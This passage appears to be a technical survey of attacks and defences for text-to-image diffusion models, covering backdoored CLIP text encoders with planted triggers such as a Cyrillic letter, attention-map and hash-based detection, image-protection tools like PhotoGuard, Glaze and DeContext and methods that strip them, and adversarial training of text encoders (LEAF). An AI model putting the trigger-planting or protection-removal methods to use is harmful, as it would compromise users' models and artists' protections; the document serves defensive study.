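Chen and Zhu call the change semantic drift. For a prompt $x$, they measure it by comparing the original encoder $f_{clean}$ with the altered one $f_{bd}$:

$$SDS(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{clean}(x),\ f_{bd}(x)\big)$$

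The test compared 120 prompts related to the target, made by combining 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", with 120 control prompts that used neutral phrases such as "studio photo". For the black-and-white target, average drift was 9.4 times as large on the related prompts as on the controls. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurry style and 1.5 for a dog.

Chen and Zhu's explanation is geometric. Training pulls triggered captions on every subject towards one small region of the embedding space, while the preserving loss is meant to keep clean captions in place. They propose that the target moves little but the space around it stretches. To test this, they took pairs of similar prompts and divided the difference between the two prompts' drifts by the original distance between them. The ratios were higher near the black-and-white target than elsewhere, and more of the variation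 lay along two directions. A simpler reason may also contribute. Few training captions mention black and white, so the preserving loss does little to protect them.

Drift in the embeddings matters to users only if it changes the pictures. Chen and Zhu generated pictures from both encoders with the same seeds and scored them with an unaltered CLIP model. For the black-and-white target, scores fell significantly more on related prompts than on controls ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$), and the worst losses were about 0.10, a third of a typical score. For the dog target, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.83$). Their numbers don't support their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts. At the fifth percentile, the loss was 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for controls, and at the first percentile the controls did slightly worse.

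The experiment also lacks an important control. Chen and Zhu retrained a clean encoder on ordinary captions for comparison, but tested it only on general prompts, not on prompts for the black-and-white style. Harmless retraining might also damage that style if the captions rarely mention it. Until this is tested, drift shows only that someone changed the encoder, not that they planted a trigger.

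### Catching the trigger in the attention maps

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can watch for its effects while the model runs. Normally, the attention map for "boat" highlights the boat and the map for "lake" highlights the water. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger gives the maps for all the words in a prompt much the same structure.

Their simpler detector measures how much the maps differ. Let $M^{(i)}$ be the map for token $i$, averaged over all 50 denoising steps, and $\bar M$ the mean of the maps for all $L$ tokens:

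$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \big\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar M \big\rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each point of the map. The detector flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. A second detector uses the covariance of the maps, which measures how they vary together, and learns from examples to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 3,000 ordinary prompts and 3,000 prompts containing triggers that had not been used to set up the detectors. Half the attacks used *Rickrolling*, and the rest used VillanDiffusion, which plants the trigger in the denoiser through an adapter and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

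| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on $F$ | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Threshold on $F$ | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

These precision figures depend on the even split between triggered and ordinary prompts. With equal numbers of each, precision $P$ and recall $R$ imply a false-alarm rate of

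$$\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

which is 3.0% for the covariance detector on *Rickrolling*. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, that rate would produce about 35 false alarms for every trigger caught. But the defender doesn't have to catch every triggered prompt, because one confirmed trigger is reason enough to discard the encoder.

To check whether a flagged prompt contains a trigger, Wang and colleagues split it in half, generate a picture from each half and keep the half whose picture resembles the original. They repeat this until one token is left, or reject the alarm if neither half gives a similar picture. The method reached an F1 score of 86.4%. It takes about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate a picture, and it assumes that the trigger replaces the whole scene. A trigger that only makes pictures black and white would be harder to find, because each half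 of the prompt produces half the scene whether or not that half contains the trigger.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors, including T2IShield, do much worse against a newer attack that hides its trigger in natural sentences than against four attacks with explicit triggers. Such sentences leave weaker traces inside the model. The tests come from the developers of a competing detector, SET, which multiplies the attention scores by various factors and checks whether the output changes as it does for ordinary prompts. They report that SET's accuracy was 6.5% better on average than the best older method's.

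Other detectors analyze how generation changes over time. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks changes in attention from step to step instead of averaging them. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on ordinary prompts to predict each denoising step from the one before, so it needs no examples of attacks. Its tests include Stable Diffusion 3.5. The method flags a prompt when the prediction error exceeds the average for ordinary prompts by a chosen number of standard deviations. If errors on ordinary prompts are normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations flags 2.3% of those prompts, and three flags 0.13%.

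All of these methods look for a disturbance in the denoiser, but a *Rickrolling* attack leaves the denoiser intact. It receives embeddings that describe Rick Astley and correctly draws him. If the encoder reproduced the target's embeddings exactly, denoising would be the same as for an ordinary request for that picture, so detection depends on the match being imperfect. The uniform attention maps may partly come from a difference in length. If the target sentence is short and the user's prompt is long, the prompt's later words may get outputs that resemble padding, and their maps would then look alike. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but comparing short and long target sentences would.

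A defender who knows the trigger can remove its effect fairly easily. Wang and colleagues used ReFACT, a method for editing facts in a text encoder, to give the trigger the same meaning as an empty prompt. Across 16 triggers, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 1%, and the similarity between pictures from prompts with the trigger and those from prompts without it rose from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers instead, cut the success rate to 20% but left the similarity at 0.53, so many of the pictures were still wrong.

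Chen and Zhu argue that this kind of repair leaves the drift in place because it changes the encoder's response to the trigger but not to "grayscale photo". That is plausible, but they didn't measure drift after a repair.

### Comparing the encoder with a trusted copy

Semantic drift may let a defender find a tampered encoder without knowing its trigger. The defender runs the same prompts through the suspect encoder and a trusted original, then looks for topics where the embeddings have moved unusually far. This takes one pass through each encoder per prompt and no image generation, so testing thousands of objects and styles is practical. The prompts need to cover many specific topics, because a random sample of captions could miss the damaged one.

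Chen and Zhu propose the drift score as a diagnostic and publish no detection rate for it. Setting a threshold for a usable detector would require testing many encoders fine-tuned without a backdoor, because an encoder retrained on watercolours, for example, might also drift most on prompts about watercolours. The method would also miss some attacks. When Chen and Zhu tested a backdoor that trains only a new token's embedding and freezes the rest of the encoder, prompts without that token showed almost no loss in CLIP score.

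An encoder that should be identical to the original can be checked more simply, by comparing its cryptographic hash with the original's. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with its weights unchanged, so any real difference in the weights is suspicious. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte does, so the comparison catches a planted trigger however well it is hidden. Some harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision, also alter the hash. In that case the defender can compare the weights directly or just use the trusted copy.

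The expected hash must come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because a fake download page can list the correct hash of a tampered file. A digital signature solves this if the user already has the publisher's genuine key. But neither a hash nor a signature shows that the publisher is honest. Struppek and colleagues advise users to check the sources of their models carefully. For a stranger's fine-tuned model or adapter, there may be little else to check, since there is no trusted original to compare it with.

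## Attacks through the input image

Stable Diffusion can also edit a picture the user supplies. The image autoencoder's encoder compresses the picture into a latent, the system adds some noise, and the denoiser removes the noise, guided by a prompt. Given a photograph of a white cow on a beach and the prompt "black cow on the beach", the system returns a similar beach with a black cow. An attack through the input image changes the pixels but not the prompt, ideally too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the denoiser starts from the latent of something else.

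Most of these attacks are meant to protect images. The attacker is a photographer or artist who alters a picture before publishing it, and the victim is whoever later tries to edit it or imitate its style. The founding case is PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. As the title suggests, they wanted to make misuse harder and didn't claim to make it impossible.

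### Moving the latent

PhotoGuard's simpler method attacks only the encoder $\mathcal{E}$. Let $x$ be the picture, $\delta$ the change to its pixels and $z_{target}$ the latent of a plain gray image. The owner looks for

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \big\lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{target} \big\rVert_2^2$$

The condition under the "min" limits the change in each colour value of each pixel to $\varepsilon$. Salman and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 16/255, or 16 of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. The search uses projected gradient descent for 200 rounds. Each round moves every colour value two steps in the direction that brings the latent closer to gray, then cuts back any change beyond the limit. Pixel values can be adjusted to follow the gradient almost exactly, so the owner doesn't face the nearest-token problem that makes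 prompt attacks difficult.

A toy calculation shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose one number in the latent is a weighted sum of the 192 colour values in an 8 by 8 patch, and all the weights have the same size $w$ but different signs. If the owner moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction its weight favours, the changes add up to $192\,w\varepsilon$. Uniform random noise within the same limit mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the sum by only

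$$\sqrt{192/3}\; w\varepsilon = 8\,w\varepsilon$$

The chosen change is therefore 24 times as effective as noise of the same strength. The real encoder isn't linear and each latent number depends on a larger area, but the same principle applies.

Once the latent resembles that of a gray image, the prompt acts on a gray image instead of the photograph. The formula also allows other targets. Mist, a later tool for artists, uses a repeating pattern, and the latent of a rooster image would also fit the formula.

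### The encoder or the whole process

In one of PhotoGuard's examples, someone takes a photograph of two men watching tennis and asks for "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the edited picture has visible flaws, but the men still wear wedding suits, because the prompt still guides the denoiser. To suppress the prompt as well, Salman and colleagues attacked the complete editing process $f$, from the supplied picture to the finished edit:

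$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \big\lVert f(x+\delta) - x_{target} \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_{target}$ is the picture the owner wants the editor to get, such as a gray square. This "diffusion attack" removed the wedding suits. But its gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which needed more memory than the researchers' 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so they used only a few steps.

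One evaluation compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. A higher Fréchet inception distance (FID) and a lower structural similarity (SSIM) mean the protection changed the edits more.

| Change to the picture | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

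FID is unreliable when computed on only 60 pictures and tends to come out too high. This may be why random noise scores 82.6 even though Salman and colleagues call those edits almost identical to the originals. The differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves, and SSIM puts the rows in the same order.

The choice of seeds favours the protection. For each original, Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit, then reused it on the protected version. This isolates the effect of the pixel changes, but the figures show only one attempt on each protected picture, and a real editor would search for a seed that works on it.

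The encoder attack ruins the edit without using the denoiser's gradients, which suggests that the autoencoder is a weak component. The diffusion attack's stronger results don't show that the denoiser is also weak, because that attack's pixel changes still reach the denoiser through the encoder.

### Models without an autoencoder

In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) avoided this problem by also attacking diffusion models that work directly on pixels. For both kinds of model, they searched for pixel changes that maximize the error in the denoiser's noise prediction, then used the altered images for ordinary edits. The table shows how much the FID of the edits rose at three limits on the pixel change.

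| Model | Works on | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | +70 | +134 | +181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | +68 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT | Latents | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | +2 | −3 | +1 |

DiT and Guided Diffusion are the fairest comparison, since both were trained on ImageNet and work on images of 256 by 256 pixels. DiT's denoiser is a transformer and Guided Diffusion's is a UNet, but Stable Diffusion also has a UNet and is even easier to attack than DiT, so Guided Diffusion's resistance can't come from its UNet. The DeepFloyd rows are weaker evidence because Stage I works on images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which gives the attacker far fewer values to change. Stage II also receives a small copy of the picture as guidance,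 and Xue and Chen left that copy unaltered.

They attribute this to the encoder amplifying the attack. They cite earlier measurements in which changes in the latent were up to ten times as large as the changes in the pixels. In a pixel model, the small change mixes directly with the added Gaussian noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove at every strength.

Xue and Chen also found that they could clean a protected picture by adding a little noise and having a pixel model remove it. For a protection called AdvDM, this lowered the FID of later edits from 297 to 161, about the same as the 166 for unprotected pictures. When they used a latent model instead, the FID was 300. One would expect this difference if the encoder is the weak component, because a latent model has to encode the altered picture before it can start cleaning it.

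### Protection that others can remove

Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, filtering or rotating a picture might undo their protection. Within two months, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that ordinary compression let an editor keep the original subject despite PhotoGuard's encoder attack. But compression doesn't always restore good edits. In Xue and Chen's tests at the same compression quality (65%), the FID for PhotoGuard fell only from 375 to 359. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), allowing larger pixel changes helps the protection survive compression but makes the published picture look noisy.

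Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a few of the artist's works and then ask for new subjects in that style. Glaze and Mist try to prevent this by attacking the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoiser's predictions. The most careful test of such protection is in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, where Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested all three tools on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned on 18 pictures per artist and generated images for ten prompts.

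Five crowd workers compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on unprotected art. The success rate is the share of judgements in which workers preferred the image from the model fine-tuned on protected art, averaged over questions about quality and style. A rate of 50% would mean the protection had no effect, and a rate near zero would mean it worked very well.

Even when nobody tried to remove Glaze's protection, style mimicry had a success rate of 30%, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning script, which an artist can't control. The best removal method, which adds noise and then runs an image upscaler, had a median success rate above 40% against each tool. It worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%).

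These rates are slightly below 50%, so the protections retained a small effect. Hönig and colleagues also had human judges pick the best result from four removal methods, and describe the results for most artists using Glaze as indistinguishable from imitation of unprotected art. But 50% is the wrong benchmark for that comparison, because the best of four pictures would beat a single competitor 80% of the time if all the pictures were equally good on average and the judges agreed on which were better.

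Their more general argument, which doesn't depend on the exact rates, is that an artist has to choose the protection first, while an imitator who has saved the picture can wait for a better way to remove it. Updating the tool doesn't protect copies already downloaded.

In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the method significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, and it released version 2.1 in response. The team objected that the upscaler also discards detail, especially in faces and textured art. It supported this with example pictures, whereas Hönig and colleagues had run a user study. The two sides mainly disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The team compares Glaze to antivirus software, which is useful even though attackers sometimes get past it. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will publish work they would otherwise have kept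 offline. Neither side measured whether artists do this. Both agree that the protection may not last, and the team itself describes Glaze as "not a permanent solution".

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against relying on these tools. Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, have together been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used public examples to learn what NightShade's changes look like. The University of Cambridge reports that their method detected protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy and then removed the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) claims more broadly that generally available image models are enough to defeat such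 schemes.

Commercial editors pose another problem, because a picture's owner usually can't compute gradients through a closed model. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that existing protections fail against such models. Its method instead tries to trigger the service's moderation so that the service refuses to edit the picture. Salman and colleagues earlier proposed that developers train future models to malfunction on pictures that already carry the protection. The protection would then act as a planted trigger, like those in tampered text encoders, but with the developer's consent.

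### Cutting off the picture in a diffusion transformer

Newer editors use the supplied picture differently. In FLUX.1 Kontext, a diffusion transformer, an encoder turns the picture into tokens, which remain alongside the tokens of the prompt and of the image being generated throughout denoising. The new image draws on the picture through attention instead of using it as the starting point for denoising.

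Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried a standard attack on this model, searching for pixel changes that maximise its prediction error. The attack caused some blur and odd lighting, but the person in the picture remained recognisable. They then manually blocked attention from the image being generated to the supplied picture, and the model produced whatever the prompt described, with no trace of the picture.

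Their method, DeContext, searches for pixel changes with a similar effect. Let $\bar a_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ in the forming image gives to position $j$ in the supplied picture, averaged over the transformer's blocks and their attention heads. The picture's average share is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar a_{ij}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of positions in the forming image and the supplied picture. The search maximises $1-r$ over 800 rounds, each with a random prompt from a list of 60 and fresh noise. It uses only the earliest denoising steps and a group of early and middle blocks, where the supplied picture has the most influence.

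The tests used pictures of 50 people from each of two collections. The table gives the similarity between the face in the supplied picture and the face in the edit, as measured by a face-recognition model, for the prompt "a photo of this person".

| Collection | Unprotected | Standard attack | DeContext |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Shen, Cui and Yang describe the result as a drop of over 70% in face-recognition accuracy, but they measured similarity scores, not how often the system identified someone. DeContext also worked on 50 everyday objects. Over six prompts, the similarity between the object and its edited version fell by 58% on average, measured with DINO, an image model that doesn't rely on captions.

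The protection's durability remains largely unknown. It works across random seeds and on prompts outside the list of 60, though less well on some of those prompts. Face similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for "Add glasses to this person", which is on the list, but only from 0.72 to 0.36 for "This person is looking at the mirror", which isn't. The method also lowered similarity from 0.62 to 0.13 on a second transformer, Step1X-Edit, but this doesn't show that a picture protected against one model is safe from the other. Shen, Cui and Yang report no tests with compression, added noise or purification, which weakened the earlier tools, and they leave closed models to future work.

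DeContext doesn't rule out the autoencoder as the weak point, because its pixel changes still reach the transformer through an encoder. Running PhotoGuard's encoder attack on FLUX.1 Kontext with the same limit on pixel changes would help test this. If moving the latent toward that of a gray image worked just as well, attention would be one way to disrupt the edit but not a distinct weakness.

Still, an editing model receives both a picture and a prompt, so these experiments can show how it uses the two together, which prompt attacks can't. PhotoGuard's encoder attack damaged the picture's contribution, but the model still drew the wedding suits. DeContext removes the person's identity, but the model still draws a realistic portrait. The two kinds of conditioning can therefore fail separately. They also interact, since PhotoGuard's diffusion attack made the model ignore the prompt by changing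 only the picture.

The two attacks on FLUX.1 Kontext also show how much an attack's success depends on its objective. When a suffix search fails, the right tokens may exist but be hard to find. Pixels are much easier to optimize, yet the standard attack failed where DeContext succeeded on the same model with the same limit. This is a reason for caution about Xue and Chen's pixel models, which resisted every attack tried on them. Those attacks were originally designed for latent models, and a different objective might work better.

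The share of attention given to the input image is also an imperfect measure of that image's influence. DeContext had little effect when the prompt asked for a complete change of scene, such as turning a portrait into a mountain hike. Shen, Cui and Yang explain that attention to the input image is already low in such cases, so DeContext has little to suppress. But the person stayed recognisable in the new scene, so even a small share of attention must have carried enough information to reproduce a face.

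## Training a text encoder to withstand altered prompts

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that mislead a model and train the model on them so that they mislead it less. This is a standard defence for image classifiers, but in 2024 Zhang and colleagues described protection against prompts with small character changes as "underexplored". A year later, *Robustness in Both Domains*, by Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, introduced LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). LEAF retrains only CLIP's text encoder, which then replaces the original encoder in Stable Diffusion.

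### Holding on to the old embedding

The Levenshtein distance between two sentences is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Bear" and "beer" are at distance 1. Let $f_0$ be the original encoder, $f_\theta$ the encoder in training and $S_i$ a caption. LEAF approximately solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{S_i':\ d_{Lev}(S_i, S_i') \leq k} \big\lVert f_0(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \big\rVert_2^2$$

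The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change of at most $k$ characters that moves the embedding furthest. The defender then minimizes this distance by training the encoder to bring the altered caption's embedding back to where the original encoder put the clean one.

The denoiser can stay unchanged because the target comes from the original encoder. It was trained to generate images from that encoder's outputs, and the new encoder is trained to reproduce them. This training requires captions but no images. Struppek and colleagues used a frozen copy of the encoder in much the same way to keep their tampered encoder working normally.

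LEAF's loss covers only the text encoder's output at the end marker, but the image generator's denoiser receives all 77 outputs. Training changes the other 76 only indirectly, through the weights that all 77 share.

### Choosing a position, then a character

To find a damaging change, LEAF picks 50 random positions in a caption, inserts a space at each one separately, and encodes the 50 results. It keeps the position where the space moved the embedding furthest, tries 50 random characters there, and keeps the character that moves the embedding furthest. This can miss the most damaging change, since a space may barely move the embedding at a position where another character would move it far. But the search takes only 100 encodings per caption, regardless of its length, so a graphics card can process a whole batch at once.

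Charmer, an older attack that Abad Rocamora had also worked on, is more thorough. It tests every position, then every character of the alphabet at the $m$ best positions. For a caption of 60 characters, an alphabet of 100 and $m = 20$, that comes to

$$(2 \times 60 + 1) + 20 \times 100 = 2{,}121$$

encodings. On a small CLIP model, attacking a batch of 128 captions took 118.19 seconds with this version of Charmer and 3.23 seconds with LEAF. After one pass through the training captions, the resulting encoders were almost equally robust.

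LEAF is only about five times faster than Charmer with $m = 1$, which took 15.17 seconds per batch and gave an equally robust encoder. That is less than the "order of magnitude" that Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim, but still useful. The final encoders went through 80,000 captions 30 times, or 18,750 batches. At these speeds, the attacks alone would take 17 hours with LEAF, 79 hours with Charmer at $m = 1$ and 26 days with the more thorough Charmer, and larger encoders would need more time.

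### News texts under attack

The first test is text classification on AG-News, a collection of short news texts in four categories. One picture represents each category, and CLIP assigns a text to the picture with the closest embedding. When Charmer could change one character, accuracy was 44.5% with the original text encoder and 63.2% with LEAF's (the paper's text rounds this to 63.3%). Accuracy on unaltered texts fell slightly, from 78.7% to 78.0%. Both text encoders were tested with an image encoder that had already been adversarially trained.

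Training on random one-character changes produced more than half of this gain, raising accuracy under attack to 54.4%. Searching for damaging changes added the last 9 points. On SST-2, a set of film reviews that are either positive or negative, hardening both encoders raised accuracy under attack from 6.8% to 23.2%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures show only that one strong attack failed, and a better one might succeed. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* describes classifiers whose predictions can be proven to withstand every change of the permitted size. On AG-News, they reach a verified accuracy of 38.80% for one-character changes and 13.93% for two-character changes. They are convolutional networks rather than CLIP models, so the gap to LEAF's 63.2% gives only a rough sense of how much harder a guarantee is to achieve.

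### Pictures from altered captions

For image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the threat model of the five-character attack and searched with Charmer. They ran Charmer separately against each encoder, which is the right way to test a defence because it evaluates the hardened encoder on captions built to defeat it.

The table gives average CLIP scores between each image and its unaltered COCO caption. LEAF versions replaced both text encoders in SDXL.

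| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Changing two characters in the caption lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by 8.5 points with the original encoder and by 5.8 with LEAF, a drop about a third smaller. The reduction on SDXL was similar. One of the altered captions for version 1.5 begins "A big burly griezly bear". With the original encoder, the model generated a footballer, perhaps because "griez" starts the name of the French player Antoine Griezmann. Images generated with LEAF showed the wrong subject less often.

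LEAF also reduced how often altered prompts produced pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5's built-in filter flagged as explicit. With the original encoder, changing two characters raised the share of flagged pictures from 0.64% to 2.16%. With LEAF, the share was 0.62%.

Whether the swap is worth making depends on how many prompts are under attack. On version 1.5, LEAF costs 0.50 points on clean captions and gains 2.27 on captions with two changed characters. If a share $q$ of prompts has such changes, the average score improves only when

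$$2.27\,q > 0.50\,(1-q)$$

which means $q$ above 18%. On SDXL the same sum gives 4%. Both shares are high for a public service, and ordinary typos do less damage than typos chosen by an attacker, so for careless typists the break-even point would be higher still.

Version 1.5 hardly benefits when the prompt has one changed character, the size of change LEAF trains on. It gains 0.43 points on COCO, less than it loses on clean captions. On Flickr30k captions, it scores lower than the original (30.37 against 30.72), although its pictures are more similar to the photographs the captions describe.

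The embeddings improved much more than the pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original encoder, changing one character reduced the embedding's similarity to the clean one to 0.56, and the pictures scored 27.5. With LEAF, changing three characters left the similarity higher, at 0.60, but the pictures scored only 22.6. Something the denoiser uses had got worse, and the similarity that LEAF trains did not measure it.

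The outputs at the damaged words probably cause the problem. If three words are damaged, the denoiser receives faulty outputs for all three, regardless of the output at the end marker. Training on all 77 outputs might help, but those of the original and altered prompts are hard to align because a damaged word usually splits into more tokens than an intact one, which shifts every later token.

### Why training excludes new words

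Without restrictions, the attack turned "bear" into "beer", "bananas" into "bandanas" and "stop sign" into "shop sign", and Stable Diffusion correctly drew what the new words described. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adopted a rule from earlier work, which rejects any change that creates a new English word. They applied it both in training and when testing the image generators.

Without the rule, training teaches the encoder that beer is a bear. Suppose that "beer" reaches the encoder with the target for "bear" in a share $w$ of cases, and with its own target otherwise. The embedding with the smallest average squared error is a mixture:

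$$(1-w)\,e_{beer} + w\,e_{bear}$$

If the same happens to "bear" in reverse, the distance between the two words shrinks from $d$ to $(1-2w)\,d$. With $w = 0.1$, they end up 20% closer.

The measurements are consistent with this. Training without the rule lowered accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, and the embeddings of ten object names bunched together. With the rule, accuracy fell only to 72.6%, but the rule reduced robustness on the news texts by about three points.

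The rule depends on a dictionary that lacks some words, such as "smurf". "Surf" can therefore still become "smurf", so the training pushes "smurf board" towards "surf board", which slightly worsens results for users who do want a smurf.

LEAF's published pseudocode accepts a change only if the altered sentence contains fewer dictionary words than before, so every training example has a broken word in it. These examples resemble CAHS-Attack's "bic)cle" but not Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which leaves every word intact. LEAF may well help against that attack too, but the image tests don't show it because they change at most four characters and apply the same rule.

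### The trouble with "pepperoni"

In principle, the same training could stop a steering attack, which adds whole words to the prompt. The encoder would learn to give the museum prompt the same embedding with and without "toppings pepperoni". But a user who really wanted pepperoni in the museum image could then no longer get it by adding those words.

A text encoder gives the same string the same embedding whoever typed it, so training cannot teach it to ignore a word only when an attacker uses it. Training it to read "bic)cle" as "bicycle" is safe because practically everyone who types "bic)cle" wants a bicycle, but training it to ignore "pepperoni" would fail most people who type that word, since they want pepperoni. Adversarial training suits changes that honest users would like the model to overlook, but most successful steering suffixes contain words it ought to respect, such as those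 for terriers, finches and hummingbirds.

A few cases lie in between. Hardly anybody would type "Rwby migration reed mone" at the end of a prompt about a car, so ignoring that combination would do little harm. But the encoder would have to discount the four words together while still responding to "migration" and "reed" in a prompt about wetlands, and LEAF's objective doesn't teach it to make that distinction.

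The better goal for the museum prompt would be a picture with both the museum and the pizza. LEAF can't train for that because its target is always the clean prompt's embedding. The target could instead be the embedding of "a museum and a pizza", but even with a new text encoder, the denoiser would still tend to drop one of two requested objects. A new text encoder also wouldn't stop an attack that alters the pixels of an input image.

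Hardening a text encoder could make some steering attacks easier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to recover captions from their embeddings with PEZ, which works much like the search behind the museum attack. It recovered 34.4% of a caption's words from the original encoder and 46.4% from the hardened one, where the text it found also matched the target embedding more closely (0.95 against 0.89). This is a gain in interpretability, as they say, but a steering attack also relies on finding text that matches a chosen embedding, and a smoother encoder seems to make such text easier to find.

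Misspelled targets raise a related problem. RIATIG generated an image of a clock from "colck", and a model whose encoder tolerates typos should draw the clock more reliably.

The closest thing to a targeted test of LEAF is a photo search experiment. The attack changed two characters in each caption to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The original encoder ranked the right photograph first for 30.7% of captions under attack, compared with 49.1% without an attack. For the hardened encoders, the figures were 40.2% and 48.7%. The test did not check whether the altered captions retrieved pictures matching the unrelated sentence, so it measures resistance to disruption more than resistance to steering.

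A simple experiment would settle much of this for image generation. The LEAF encoders are public, load like any other CLIP model, and include a ViT-H/14, the design that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses. Testing the 20 suffixes that Yang and colleagues published for that version on the LEAF encoder would show whether hardening blocks any of them. I would guess that "terrier" still works.

LEAF may be more useful against planted triggers. One such trigger is a Cyrillic "о" that makes the model generate an image of Rick Astley from any prompt containing it. This one-character change has an enormous effect on the embedding, and LEAF searches for such changes. If the search included Cyrillic letters, training might both expose and remove the trigger, but a search limited to the English alphabet would never try the letter.

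### An outside test

Tran and Rossetto tested the hardened ViT-H/14 on video search in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*. They ran 190 queries against about a million video frames, altered each query in everyday ways and compared the rankings before and after. For typos, punctuation and changes of case, the LEAF encoder was one of the two, out of seven tested, whose rankings changed least. The seven also included a standard ViT-H/14 trained on the same kind of data, so the stability probably comes from the fine-tuning rather than the size of the model.

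Paraphrases and synonyms still reshuffled the search results badly, which is consistent with LEAF's training on many words with altered characters but no rewordings. The model that handled them best, though not well, used a large language model as its text encoder. Paraphrases would be legitimate training examples because users who type them want the same picture, but generating them automatically without changing the meaning is harder than swapping a letter. The search test also uses only CLIP's single embedding, which LEAF trains directly, so it doesn't resolve the doubts about the other 76 outputs.

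### Retraining the encoder for other purposes

Other researchers retrain the text encoder to suppress a subject. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, used 30,000 unsafe prompts and 30,000 safe ones. With $L_u$ as the average shift in the embeddings of safe prompts and $L_e$ as that of unsafe ones, they minimised

$$L_u - \lambda L_e$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. The result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was a reduction of about 99% in the explicit content that a detector found, on four sets of hand-written prompts. The formula pushes unsafe prompts away from their old embeddings without saying where they should go, which makes it, oddly enough, an untargeted attack that the developer carries out on the model's own encoder.

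An earlier method, AdvUnlearn, trains the encoder through the denoiser's noise predictions. The goal is for unwanted prompts to lead to the same prediction as an empty prompt, and for other prompts to lead to the same prediction as before. Hu and colleagues report that this changes pictures for safe prompts more than their own method does. But AdvUnlearn has the advantage of measuring what the denoiser does with the text, which LEAF does not.

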